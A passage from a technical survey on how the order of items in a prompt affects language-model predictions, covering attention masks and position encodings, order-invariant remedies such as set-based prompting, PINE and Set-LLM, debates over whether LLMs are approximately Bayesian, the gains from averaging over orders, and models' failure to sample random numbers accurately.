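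Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, tested the two components separately. They fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions, with and without position encodings. In some versions they also replaced the causal mask with one that lets all tokens in the prompt use each other's information. They measured average accuracy over different orders of the options and worst-case accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order tested. The table gives results for CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and SIQA (social situations).

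| Causal mask in prompt | Position encoding | CommonsenseQA, average | CommonsenseQA, worst case | SIQA, average | SIQA, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 78.3% | 69.6% | 74.8% | 63.0% |
| Yes | No | 68.5% | 57.3% | 63.2% | 48.6% |
| No | Yes | 79.0% | 71.0% | 74.4% | 65.7% |
| No | No | 49.1% | 49.1% | 51.0% | 51.0% |

Order stopped mattering only when both the position encoding and the mask were removed. Removing the encoding while keeping the mask widened the gap between average and worst-case accuracy, from about 9 to 11 points on CommonsenseQA and from 12 to 15 on SIQA. The original model had learned to use position encodings, so removing them made it less accurate, and a less certain model changes its answers more easily. The wider gap therefore doesn't show that the mask is the stronger cause.

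With neither component, as in the last row, the model treats the whole prompt as an unordered bag of words and accuracy falls to about half, which is why nobody builds ordinary language models this way. A useful remedy has to remove the order of the options while keeping the order of the words inside each one.

### Changing the labels in a trained model

Chlon and colleagues studied the role of position encodings in Qwen2.5-7B by changing only the position numbers the model received, keeping its weights and the text fixed. In one condition, the numbering restarted at the beginning of each example, so the numbers marked the order of words within an example but not the order of the examples. In another, each example's numbering started from a random number.

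They used two tasks with sixteen examples each. In the first, the model predicted the next item from exchangeable data. In the second, the answer depended on the first example. For each of 64 items per task, they tried sixteen orders and measured how much the predictions varied. They also measured the loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct answer, where lower is better.

| Task | Position numbers | Variance across orders | Loss |
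|---|---|---|---|
| Order irrelevant | Normal | 0.0051 | 0.616 |
| Order irrelevant | Restarted in each example | 0.00024 | 0.636 |
| Order irrelevant | Random starting points | 0.0053 | 0.683 |
| First example matters | Normal | 0.0022 | 0.124 |
| First example matters | Restarted in each example | 0.0105 | 0.660 |
| First example matters | Random starting points | 0.0202 | 0.379 |

Restarting the numbers cut the variance on the exchangeable task by a factor of 21. Unfamiliar numbering alone can't explain the drop, because random starting points were also unfamiliar and left the variance about the same. The loss rose by only 0.02, but that may be a noticeable part of what the model had learned from the examples. If the task had two outcomes, a constant forecast of one half would have a loss of 0.693, and restarting the numbers would have removed about a quarter of the model's advantage over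 that forecast.

When the first example mattered, the same change raised the loss from 0.124 to 0.660, which corresponds to a drop in the typical probability of the correct answer from 0.88 to 0.52. The causal mask was still in place, so the network could in principle have worked out which example came first, but it evidently depended on the position numbers. This suggests that in an ordinary trained model most of the order effect comes through the position encodings, while a model trained without them learns to get the same information from the mask. The mask may also account for some of the variance that remained on the exchangeable task.

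In a second experiment, Chlon and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers from scratch on coin-flip sequences, either without position encodings or with one of four kinds. The variance across orders was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ without position encodings, no more than rounding error, and between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ with them. They conclude that the failure of exchangeability is "a property of the encoding a transformer is given, not of the architecture".

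That conclusion is too broad. Without position encoding, these networks formed their predictions by pooling information from all the tokens in a way that ignores order, so the near-zero variance follows from the design, and the experiment confirms that the design worked. It doesn't rule out the causal mask as a source of order sensitivity in ordinary language models. Kazemnejad and colleagues' theorem and Egressy and Stühmer's experiments both show that the mask can convey order by itself.

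The small networks with position encodings had a variance at least 5,000 times smaller than that of Qwen2.5-7B on the exchangeable task. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one likely explanation is that the small networks were trained only on data whose order meant nothing. Position encodings let a model respond to order, but how strongly it responds also depends on its training.

The length of the list may matter too. Chlon and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which order affects the forecast only through an average of the position encodings of the ones in a sequence of zeros and ones. For a list of t observations, the standard deviation of the expected log score across orders is at most

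Lσ / (2√(t − 1))

where σ measures how much the encodings differ between positions and L how strongly the forecast responds to them. If L and σ stay the same, going from 17 to 65 observations halves this bound. A real transformer need not follow this rule, since it can give a few positions much more weight than the rest.

### What models store

An exchangeable forecast for coin flips needs only the number of heads and the number of flips. Chlon and colleagues tested whether models encode these counts with probes, which are simple linear formulas that predict a quantity from a model's internal vectors. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probes recovered both counts with an R² of 0.9998, where 1 is a perfect fit.

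This figure probably makes the models look better than they are. The number of heads tends to grow with the number of flips, so a probe that found only the position in the list would predict both counts fairly well. The share of heads is harder to predict, and its R² was 0.90 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama.

A probe can also find information that a model never uses. To check for this, Chlon and colleagues took pairs of prompts with different counts and copied part of Qwen's internal state from its run on one prompt into its run on the other. They scored the effect from 0, if the forecast did not move, to 1, if it moved all the way to the first prompt's forecast. Using other pairs of prompts, they chose four directions in the internal vectors to capture the difference in counts. Copying only these directions gave scores of 0.88 and 0.85 in the two layers reported, while random directions of the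 same size gave about −0.05. The model therefore uses something close to a running count to make its forecast, although position information also reaches the output and can shift the forecast.

A model can predict coin flips from counts alone, but when a prompt contains several distinct facts, it has to find the right one. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found that models do this using the order in which the facts appear. Suppose a prompt says that Alice eats an apple and Bob eats a pear. Zhou measured how the model's internal state changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob, and averaged this change over many prompts with different names and foods. The resulting vector roughly represents moving from the first fact to the second.

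Zhou then took new prompts with four facts each and added such vectors to the model's state, without changing the question. If the vector pointed from the first fact to the second, for example, a model asked about the first person should answer with the second person's food. This worked in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length worked in at most 0.01%.

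The vectors follow the order of facts rather than the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. When the models were asked about Carol, their state was closer to the usual state for second facts in at least 96% of cases. Zhou found the same kind of addressing in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and in one model it appeared early in training.

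A model can use order internally and still give answers that don't depend on it. If it retrieves the second fact as reliably as the first, swapping them changes their addresses but not the answer. But Zhou found that the first fact is the easiest to retrieve, while the addresses of later facts are closer together and easier to confuse. This could be one source of order effects in long prompts. It also means that removing all information about the order of facts might remove something the model uses to look them up.

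### Hiding the order of selected items

Several remedies hide the order of certain parts of the prompt, such as answer options or retrieved documents, and leave the rest unchanged. The user has to mark these parts because the method cannot detect whether their order carries information.

Set-based prompting, a method from McIlroy-Young and colleagues, gives every option the same starting position, so if the options begin at position 8, the first word of each is at position 8. It also changes the mask so that the words in one option cannot use information from another, while the text after the options can use all of them. Reordering the options then changes neither the position numbers nor the mask, and the output provably stays the same.

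The method needs no training and works with any transformer whose mask and position numbers the user can change. However, the model has to process an arrangement that was absent from its training, and with less information. An option such as "all of the above" makes little sense in isolation, although the model can still combine it with the other options when processing later text. In tests on GPT-2 and on Llama 2 and 3 models, accuracy with the method usually stayed within the range that reordering produced in the unmodified model. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) reports that training on prompts in this format significantly improves accuracy.

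Wang and colleagues argue that separating the items discards too much information. They found that an earlier method, which also blocked attention between documents, did badly when the model had to generate text. Their method, PINE, lets each document use information from all the others while keeping the usual causal order within each document. It still needs position numbers, so it computes how relevant the documents are to each other without using position, and places the more relevant ones closer. Because this ranking depends only on content, the output doesn't depend on the original order.

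PINE also requires no training, but it needs extra computation to rank the documents. Wang and colleagues tested it on judging pairs of answers, answering questions from documents, generating molecules and solving mathematics problems. It helped most with judging pairs of reasoning answers, raising accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points. With PINE, Llama-3-70B judged one set of these pairs better than the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o available in 2024.

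Set-LLM, the method of Egressy and Stühmer, retrains the model to work with the changed structure. Like set-based prompting, it starts every option at the same position and prevents options from attending to each other, but it lets all other tokens in the prompt attend to one another. Without the block between options, the model could not tell "Paris is great, London is awful" from "Paris is awful, London is great", because the words have the same positions in both and nothing ties "great" to one city.

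Egressy and Stühmer applied Set-LLM to five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, training each on about 10,000 general examples and then separately on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Set-LLM had higher average accuracy than ordinary models with the same training in 18 of 20 cases, and higher worst-case accuracy in all 20. It also beat a majority vote over the possible orders in 16 of 20 cases, although the vote needs up to 24 runs for a question with four options and Set-LLM needs one. These results cover only multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how well the retrained models would write long answers.

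The guarantee also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and these differences can build up over many layers. Egressy and Stühmer trained their models with 16-bit numbers but had to evaluate them with 32-bit numbers, which is slower, to get identical outputs for every input order.

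### Training on exchangeable data

Another approach is to train a model to ignore order. Ye and Namkoong compared three ways of doing this on an artificial task, in which a transformer predicted the next value from a series of noisy points on a line. The first shuffled the data during training. The second added a penalty whenever the model's forecast for the next observation differed from its forecast for the one after that, which pushes the model towards the martingale property. The third used a new design that removed position encodings, added a special mask, and combined each input and its value into a single token.

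The new design did best by a wide margin, though it had only 0.2 million parameters and the GPT-2 model used for comparison had 9 million. After training on sequences of only eight points, it predicted well on longer ones. But it differed from GPT-2 in several ways at once, so the mask may not explain the improvement. Simply removing the position encodings from GPT-2 also helped.

*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares an author with the first study, shows that masks of this kind can guarantee only order invariance. A model with such a mask can still lack the martingale property, as the red-and-blue forecaster from the first section does. The earlier study had treated these two properties as the same.

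Mittal and colleagues also compared an order-invariant mask with the standard causal mask on artificial curves. The two performed about equally well on sequences as long as those in training. On longer ones, the causal mask did about 10% better, and it needed up to 20% less data to learn. It also took much less computation to run. With a causal mask, new observations cannot affect the vectors of earlier ones, so the software can store and reuse those vectors. With the order-invariant mask, it has to recompute all of them after each new observation, so doubling the length of a generated sequence takes roughly eight times as much computation instead of four.

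With suitable training data, even a transformer of ordinary design can learn to treat some symbols as nearly interchangeable. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 tiny transformers, each with a causal mask, position encodings and about 4,000 parameters, on groups of three symbols, one for a hidden cause and two for its effects, in random order. The models learned to treat the two effects as interchangeable, to within their general prediction error, which is close to what exchangeability requires. Language models have far fewer examples from which to learn to ignore order, because order usually matters in the text they train on.

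A model that doesn't write from left to right may still have this problem. Diffusion language models start from masked text and can fill in the missing tokens in any order. *Path-Dependent Denoising* (Kim, 2026) shows that the probability of a finished text can depend on the order in which the model fills it in, unless all the model's predictions are consistent with a single joint distribution. A perfectly trained model would meet this condition, but the design of a real one generally doesn't guarantee it. This result concerns the order of generation, not the order of data in the prompt, but in both cases a flexible design doesn't by itself make the probabilities consistent.

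None of these studies tested its remedy on a leading model of 2026. The largest model tested was Llama-3-70B, in the PINE study. The penalties and masks for exchangeable data have so far worked only in small networks on artificial tasks. Set-based prompting, PINE and Set-LLM all require control over the model's attention mask and position numbers, which commercial services generally do not give users.

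## How much order sensitivity costs a predictor

A user who cannot change a model's attention mask can still ask the same question with its data in several orders and average the forecasts. This requires a call for each order, so it is worthwhile only if order sensitivity makes forecasts noticeably worse. How much worse also matters for an older dispute about whether language models are approximately Bayesian. A model whose forecasts depend on the order of exchangeable data cannot be exactly Bayesian about those data, but its forecasts might still be close to Bayesian ones.

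### The dispute over Bayesian prediction

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the account that later work in this tradition builds on. They start from the fact that a document usually keeps to one form. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading, which they call a latent concept, and average its predictions over the possible concepts:

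p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", concepts in which a nationality follows a name have most of the weight, so the most likely continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish".

A list of people and their nationalities is unlike a real biography, which would not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor of their artificial documents still settles on the right answer as examples accumulate, if each example reveals more about the concept than the odd jumps obscure. They also trained small transformers on documents generated from five concepts, and these learned from examples in the prompt. This learning failed when the training documents all shared one concept or when the prompt used a concept absent from training.

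In the same experiments, Xie and colleagues put sets of four examples into all 24 possible orders, and accuracy differed by 10 to 40 percentage points between orders of the same set. This is consistent with their theory, because each of their concepts is a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain whose states can only be inferred from the text, and such a process is not exchangeable. An ideal Bayesian with this prior reads the prompt as one continuous document and takes the order of the examples into account. The order effects could therefore come from the prior, but they could also come from imperfect training.

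*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large models in practical settings. Falck and colleagues argued against that account, using data whose order a Bayesian's forecasts should ignore. In a workshop version of their work, *Are Large Language Models Bayesian?*, they concluded that the failed martingale tests falsify the Bayesian hypothesis. The disagreement arises partly because the two sides mean different priors, since Xie and colleagues never assumed that the model's prior was exchangeable. The result from Xie and colleagues is also narrower than its reputation suggests, because it is not a theorem about arbitrary natural-language prompts, as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out.

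Chlon and colleagues accept that order sensitivity rules out exact Bayesian prediction. They argue that the useful question is how much order sensitivity worsens the forecasts, and they measure this in log loss.

### Log loss and KL divergence

The log loss of a forecast is −ln q(y), where q(y) is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. If a patient recovers, a forecast that gave recovery a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, and one that gave it 0.2 has a loss of 1.61. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. In bits, the loss is also roughly the length of the code that a compression program using those forecasts would need to record the outcome, so extra log loss means extra code length.

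Suppose outcomes really do occur with the probabilities b of some reference forecast. A forecaster who uses q instead pays an average extra loss of

KL(b‖q) = Σ b(y) ln(b(y) / q(y))

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the two forecasts agree and positive otherwise. In what follows, it is the regret of q.

In the headache trial, suppose the reference gives the next patient a 0.7 chance of recovery, while the model gives 0.6 under one order of the records and 0.8 under another. The first order has a regret of

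0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) = 0.0216 nats

and the second has a regret of 0.0282 nats. The average is 0.0249.

### What averaging over orders gains

The order-averaged prediction in this example is 0.7, which matches the reference, so its regret is zero. Averaging has gained the full 0.0249 nats. In general, write q_g for the forecast under order g and q̄ for the order-averaged prediction. Adding and subtracting ln q̄ in the formula for regret gives

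average of KL(b‖q_g) over orders = KL(b‖q̄) + J

where J = Σ b(y) [ln q̄(y) − average of ln q_g(y) over orders]. The regret of a typical single order is thus the regret of the order-averaged prediction plus J, the gain from averaging. J is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms.

Averaging usually leaves some regret. If the two orders give 0.8 and 0.9, both forecasts are too high and so is their mean.

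| Forecasts (reference 0.7) | Average regret of one order | Regret of the average | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.0249 | 0 | 0.0249 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.0909 | 0.0720 | 0.0189 |

In the second row, averaging removes only a fifth of the regret, and the order that gives 0.8 does better than the average. Averaging is only guaranteed to beat a randomly chosen order. It also leaves errors that are the same in every order. The larger models that Samanta and colleagues tested, for instance, often gave forecasts too close to 0 or 1. A forecast of 0.95 where the reference is 0.75 has a regret of 0.225 nats, nine times the average regret in the first row.

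For two outcomes and small differences between orders, J is roughly v / (2b(1 − b)), where v is the variance of the forecast across orders. For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8, v is 0.01 and the formula gives 0.024. Because v depends on the square of the difference between the forecasts, J falls quickly as they get closer. For forecasts of 0.69 and 0.71, the formula gives a value a hundredth as large.

The decomposition holds for any predictor, Bayesian or not. The second row shows that the theorem doesn't imply that a transformer's order-averaged prediction is the Bayesian one, although the paper's title, *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, suggests that it is. Finding out how close the averaged prediction comes to a Bayesian reference requires measurement.

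Earlier versions of the paper claimed more. *"Bayesian in expectation" is not a theorem (yet)* (2025) criticized the first version in detail, objecting that its central identity mixed two incompatible measures of information and had the wrong sign. According to the critique, that version also stated a law for how order effects shrink with the length of the data without deriving it, and its experiments did not measure the martingale property.

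The critic also disputed the claim that a transformer's total code length for n coin flips exceeds the theoretical minimum by at most on the order of √n log n, arguing that a simple code based on the observed frequency has an excess that does not grow with n. But the critic's calculation gives an excess of about −0.72 bits, which is impossible because no real code can beat the minimum on average. The calculation omits the bits needed to transmit the frequency. Including them gives an excess of about ½ log₂ n, or 4 bits for 200 flips, while √n log₂ n is 108. The critic is therefore right that the claimed bound was too loose to be very useful. The latest version relies on the decomposition and on direct measurements, and keeps the mathematics of position encodings only as an illustration.

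### Measurements on coin flips and digits

Chlon and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on sequences drawn from two symbols (coin flips) or four. They compared the models' order-averaged predictions with the Bayesian rule that adds ½ to every count, which gives heads a probability of (heads + ½)/(n + 1) after n flips. The table shows the difference in bits per prediction.

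| Data | Model | 4 examples | 16 examples | 64 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two symbols | 7B | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.0022 |
| Two symbols | 14B | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.0010 |
| Four symbols | 7B | 0.116 | 0.050 | 0.015 | 0.0049 |
| Four symbols | 14B | 0.132 | 0.050 | 0.018 | 0.0046 |

These KL divergences put the model's forecast first, KL(q̄‖b), so they are not exactly regrets, but the two directions nearly agree when the forecasts are close. Single orders did worse than these averages. A Bayesian who has seen 256 flips and has to estimate the rate has a log loss about 0.003 bits per flip higher than someone who knows it. At that length, the averaged model's departure from the Bayesian rule adds about as much loss as uncertainty about the rate does.

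A forecaster that just repeats the observed frequencies could also come close to the Bayesian rule, since the two converge as data accumulate. Chlon and colleagues therefore compared the model's distance from each. With four examples, the 7B model was closer to the Bayesian rule than to the observed frequencies, by 0.134 bits for two symbols and 0.762 bits for four symbols. With 256 examples, the two distances differed by at most 0.001 bits.

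However, raw frequencies are a weak baseline for short sequences because they give zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared. Of the four-symbol sequences of length four, 98% lacked at least one symbol, so a forecaster can look more Bayesian just by avoiding zeros. When Chlon and colleagues compared the model with a rule that adds 1 to every count, the differences were at most 0.017 bits and had no consistent sign. They note that this rule is itself Bayesian, so the result doesn't count against them. But the comparison with raw frequencies excludes only a rule that few people would use on four observations.

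Regrets were much larger on a harder task. The prompt listed pairs of digits in which the second depended on the first through a noisy linear relationship, and the model had to predict the second digit of the next pair. After 100 pairs, the regret was 0.131 bits for the 7B model and 0.160 bits for the 14B model. With two input digits instead of one, it was about 0.32 bits for both, some 65 times the highest regret for the symbols at 256 examples. The near-perfect results on coin flips therefore do not carry over even to simple regression. Still, in at least 85% of cases, the models' forecasts were closer to the full Bayesian prediction, which allows for uncertainty about the line, than to a prediction from the single best-fitting line.

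### Measurements on questions and evidence

Real questions usually have no Bayesian reference, but one can still measure the gain from averaging. On the 1,200 MMLU questions from the first section, averaging over the sixteen orders of the worked examples lowered the log loss from 0.7235 to 0.7212. This improvement of 0.0023 nats is equivalent to raising the typical probability of the correct answer from 0.485 to 0.486. Accuracy went from 69.9% to 70.1%, and the 95% interval for the change was −0.2 to +0.7 percentage points.

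Chlon and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0002 for the improvement in log loss from averaging predictions over sixteen orders of the examples. On any question, averaging cannot give a higher log loss than the mean of those sixteen orders, so only the size of the improvement is informative, and it was tiny. Compared with the examples' original order, which a user would otherwise have used, averaging improved log loss by 0.0031 nats, with an interval that includes zero.

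The gain was far larger when the shuffled items were passages of evidence. Chlon and colleagues tested two small models on 3,059 questions from five benchmarks, with 3 to 60 passages per question. Averaging over orders gained 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which multiplies the typical probability of each correct token by 1.11. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gain was 0.0098 nats, which raises that probability by about 1%. The gains differed tenfold even though the models are similar in size, so a measurement on one model is weak evidence about another.

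In both models, forecasts disagreed more between orders when there were more passages. The simplified analysis of coin flips in the previous section suggested instead that order effects shrink as the list grows. The results differ probably because passages, unlike flips, don't all carry equal weight. If one passage out of sixty contains the answer, the forecast can depend heavily on where that passage falls.

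### What a small average can hide

Order can have a large effect on individual questions even when the average regret is only 0.002 nats. Suppose that order has no effect on 49 out of 50 questions. On the fiftieth, the reference probability is 0.5, and the model gives 0.29 or 0.71 depending on the order, so the order determines which answer the model favors. The regret on that question is 0.1 nats, which makes the average over all fifty 0.002.

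Chlon and colleagues prove a bound on the average size of such effects. If the forecasts under two randomly chosen orders differ by d, the average of d² is at most twice the average regret in nats. An average regret of 0.002 nats therefore allows a typical (root-mean-square) difference of up to about 6 percentage points. In the MMLU results, order also changed some answers, although accuracy hardly moved. The averaged prediction was wrong on 359 of the 1,200 questions, and for 40 of these at least one of the sixteen orders ranked the correct answer first. The answer therefore depended on the order for at least 3% of all questions.

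Log loss can also be the wrong measure for a decision. If the drug company continues its trial only when the forecast is above 0.65, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 lead to opposite decisions, even though the order sensitivity adds only 0.0249 nats to the log loss. The company cares about the cost of stopping a good trial, which log loss does not include.

Chlon and colleagues replaced 1% of each forecast with a uniform distribution over the symbols, which made the symbol results look better than the models' raw output. They did this to keep probabilities away from zero, where a single confident mistake can have an enormous log loss. But users would want to know about confident mistakes. With two possible symbols, if the reference gives one a probability of 0.01 and the model gives it 0.0001, the regret is 0.052 bits before the adjustment and 0.003 bits after it.

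Chlon and colleagues also rescaled the probabilities of the allowed symbols to add up to one, ignoring the probability of other tokens. With 256 examples, this hardly matters because the allowed symbols already had at least 99.8% of the probability. With four examples of two symbols, they had only 91% under the 7B model. Without rescaling, the loss would be about 0.14 bits higher, a difference more than ten times the 0.011 in the table. Chlon and colleagues report these shares and call the adjusted forecasts an evaluated code, which they distinguish from the model's native behaviour.

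The audits covered only Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The 14B model was no better than the 7B model on most of the digit tasks, so the results show no clear trend with model size to extrapolate to the leading models of 2026.

### Other evidence for and against Bayesian behaviour

The coin-flip study by Gupta and colleagues supports both sides. All the models they tested began with a bias towards heads. Models without instruction training gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different rate. Actual flips influenced the forecasts more than stated rates did. As few as three flips improved the forecasts significantly, though even a hundred did not bring them all the way to the true rate. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the errors came from poor priors rather than faulty updating, and a predictor with a poor prior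 can still be Bayesian.

The paper's estimates of how quickly the models discount old flips are harder to reconcile with that conclusion. It describes the discount as slight, but the fitted values of the factor γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. However long the list, all the past flips together count for at most 1/(1 − γ) new ones, which is about 11 flips when γ is 0.91 and 1.4 when it is 0.31.

If Llama-3.1-8B discounted a long run of fair coin flips with its fitted γ of 0.88, its forecast would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.13, and its average regret would be about 0.03 nats, or 0.05 bits. This is about twenty times the 0.0022 bits that Chlon and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-7B after averaging over orders. Averaging would explain much of the gap because it almost completely cancels the effect of discounting. But Gupta and colleagues fitted γ on sequences whose bias changed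 halfway, and the models may discount less when the bias is steady.

A transformer can learn to make predictions that barely depend on the order of the data if its training rewards this. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) trained one to make Bayesian predictions in a classification task. The model had an ordinary causal mask, and nothing in its design guaranteed order invariance. Across ten orders of the same data, its predictions changed very little and stayed close to the best possible ones.

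On unfamiliar prompts, however, an exact Bayesian forecast can be poor, because the prior may leave out the process that produced the prompt. *A Research Question*, a short research note, gives an example. Suppose a model trains on sequences from two kinds of coin, one with a 2/3 chance of heads and one with a 1/3 chance, and is then tested on a fair coin. Each head doubles the odds of the first kind and each tail halves them. After 55 heads in 100 flips, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the first kind, and an exact Bayesian forecasts heads with a probability of almost 2/3. After 45 heads, the forecast is almost 1/3. Either forecast has a regret of about 0.059 nats against the true rate, while a model that gave both kinds of coin similar weight would forecast about 1/2 and have almost no regret.

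The Bayesian in this example is order invariant, yet does worse than a less Bayesian model. In *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) studied how small transformers respond to prompts unlike their training data. The transformers were less likely than a Bayesian to commit to a single possibility. They could also combine familiar rules in new ways on prompts that had zero probability under the training distribution, where Bayes' rule does not define a prediction. A related workshop paper, *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, suggests that the networks learn general procedures rather than only fitting the mixture of sources in their training data.

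These results weaken the Bayesian account as an explanation of everything a model does, but they do not show that a model's departures from Bayesian prediction are always harmful. They also mean that a model's distance from a Bayesian reference measures a loss only if the reference suits the data.

In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth tested popular ways of approximating Bayesian inference in neural networks. They found that these methods also updated inconsistently, forgot old data when new data arrived and violated the kind of coherence that the martingale test checks. If such failures mean that language models are not approximately Bayesian, then many of these methods are not either. The measured loss on a particular task is more useful than the label "approximately Bayesian" to someone deciding whether to trust a forecast.

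### Averaging in practice

To average over orders, a user can proceed as follows.

1. Decide which items may move, such as worked examples or retrieved passages, and keep the words inside each item in place.
2. Draw several orders at random and run the prompt once in each.
3. Record the probability of each possible answer, matching answers by content if their letters have moved.
4. Take the mean of the probabilities for each answer.

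If an answer has several tokens, the user multiplies the token probabilities within each order before averaging across orders. If a service doesn't provide token probabilities, the user can sample one answer under each of many random orders and count the results, since each answer is a draw from the order-averaged prediction.

Most of the benefit of averaging over orders comes from the first few. The variance of an average over k random orders is 1/k that of a single order, so k orders capture roughly 1 − 1/k of the total gain. Chlon and colleagues measured this on multiple-choice versions of school mathematics problems.

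| Orders averaged | Log loss | Improvement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.542 | | 43.2% |
| 2 | 1.516 | 0.026 | 42.6% |
| 4 | 1.502 | 0.041 | 43.0% |
| 8 | 1.495 | 0.048 | 42.9% |

If eight orders capture seven eighths of the total gain, the rule predicts improvements of 0.027 for two orders and 0.041 for four, almost exactly matching the measured improvements. A user can therefore run a small sample of questions in two orders and double the improvement to estimate the most that averaging could achieve. If that estimate is close to the 0.002 nats of the MMLU audit, sixteen calls per question are a poor use of money. For long lists of evidence, even two or four orders may be worthwhile.

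Averaging made the mathematics forecasts only slightly less overconfident. The calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 0.320 to 0.310. Averaging also doesn't make a model exchangeable, because it doesn't restore the martingale property.

Averaging over orders is wrong when the order carries meaning. Suppose a model reads a patient's temperatures in date order and gives a probability of 0.95 to the correct conclusion, that the patient is recovering. If it gives that conclusion 0.3 under each of three shuffled orders, the average of all four is 0.46. Averaging is also wrong for a chain of reasoning or instructions that must be followed in sequence.

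A fall in log loss does not by itself show that averaging was appropriate, because the averaged prediction has a lower log loss than the single orders do on average, whether or not order matters. Chlon and colleagues also averaged over sixteen orders on tasks where order matters. On questions about following directions, log loss fell from 1.86 to 1.47, but accuracy also fell slightly, from 65.0% to 64.4%. The averaged prediction should be compared with the prediction from the original order, and deciding which items may move requires knowledge of the task.

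## Asking for many answers within one context

Averaging over orders takes a separate call for each order. Someone who wants a thousand answers to one prompt may prefer to request them all in a single response, which is cheaper and faster. But each answer can then depend on the ones before it.

Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, asked GPT-4o for a random digit from 0 to 9. In separate calls, it answered 7 about 70% of the time. When they repeated the request within one conversation, each digit came up about 10% of the time. These proportions are right for a random digit, but the answers were not independent, because GPT-4o could balance the digits only by conditioning on its earlier answers.

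The separate calls may well have been independent draws, but they came from a distribution that gives 7 a probability of 70%. More calls would not correct this. The standard error of the share of 7s falls from about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 calls to about 0.14 points with 100,000, but the share stays near 70% instead of 10%.

Whether 70% is an error depends on what the user wants. For a researcher studying how GPT-4o answers this prompt, 70% is the right result and the 10% from the conversation would be misleading. Someone who needs random digits would do better with the conversation, though its digits are not random either.

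### A thousand numbers from eleven models

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked eleven models for 1,000 numbers from each of fifteen distributions, once in a single response and once through 1,000 separate calls. The distributions ranged from a coin with a 70% chance of a 1 to complicated ones with heavy tails. For each list, they tested whether the frequencies fitted the target distribution at a significance level of 0.01, so a perfect random-number generator would pass about 99% of the tests.

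| Model | Passed in a single response | Passed in separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 of 15 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-pro, GPT-OSS-120B | 2 each | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemma-3-27B | 1 each | 0 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B, Mistral-Small-3.2, Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 0 |

The median model passed one of fifteen distributions (7%) in a single response. With separate calls, ten of the eleven models passed none, and Llama-4-Scout passed only the coin.

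Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each list was from its target. For a coin, their measure is the difference in the share of 1s. With separate calls, five models were 0.32 away from a reference sample, almost certainly because they answered 1 every time. If the drug company told one of these models that 70% of patients recover and had it simulate one patient per call, every simulated patient would recover. The error came from the models' probabilities, not from the software that draws the tokens. The models gave nearly all the probability to the likelier outcome, instead of giving it 0.7 and the other outcome 0.3.

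Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o and Gemma-3 at four temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. With separate calls, only one of the 120 combinations of model, temperature and distribution passed.

The same problem appeared in more practical tasks. Six models wrote 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions, one per call, with instructions to spread the correct answers evenly over the four positions. GPT-OSS-120B put the correct answer at C 55% of the time and at A less than 5%. Each call had no access to the other questions' answer positions, so the model could follow the instruction only by choosing a position at random. When asked to describe people whose heights varied with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the models produced standard deviations between 1 and 6 cm.

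When DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 produced a list in a single response, longer lists at first matched the target more closely, but the match worsened beyond 1,000 numbers. Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to correction based on the earlier numbers and the decline to accumulating errors.

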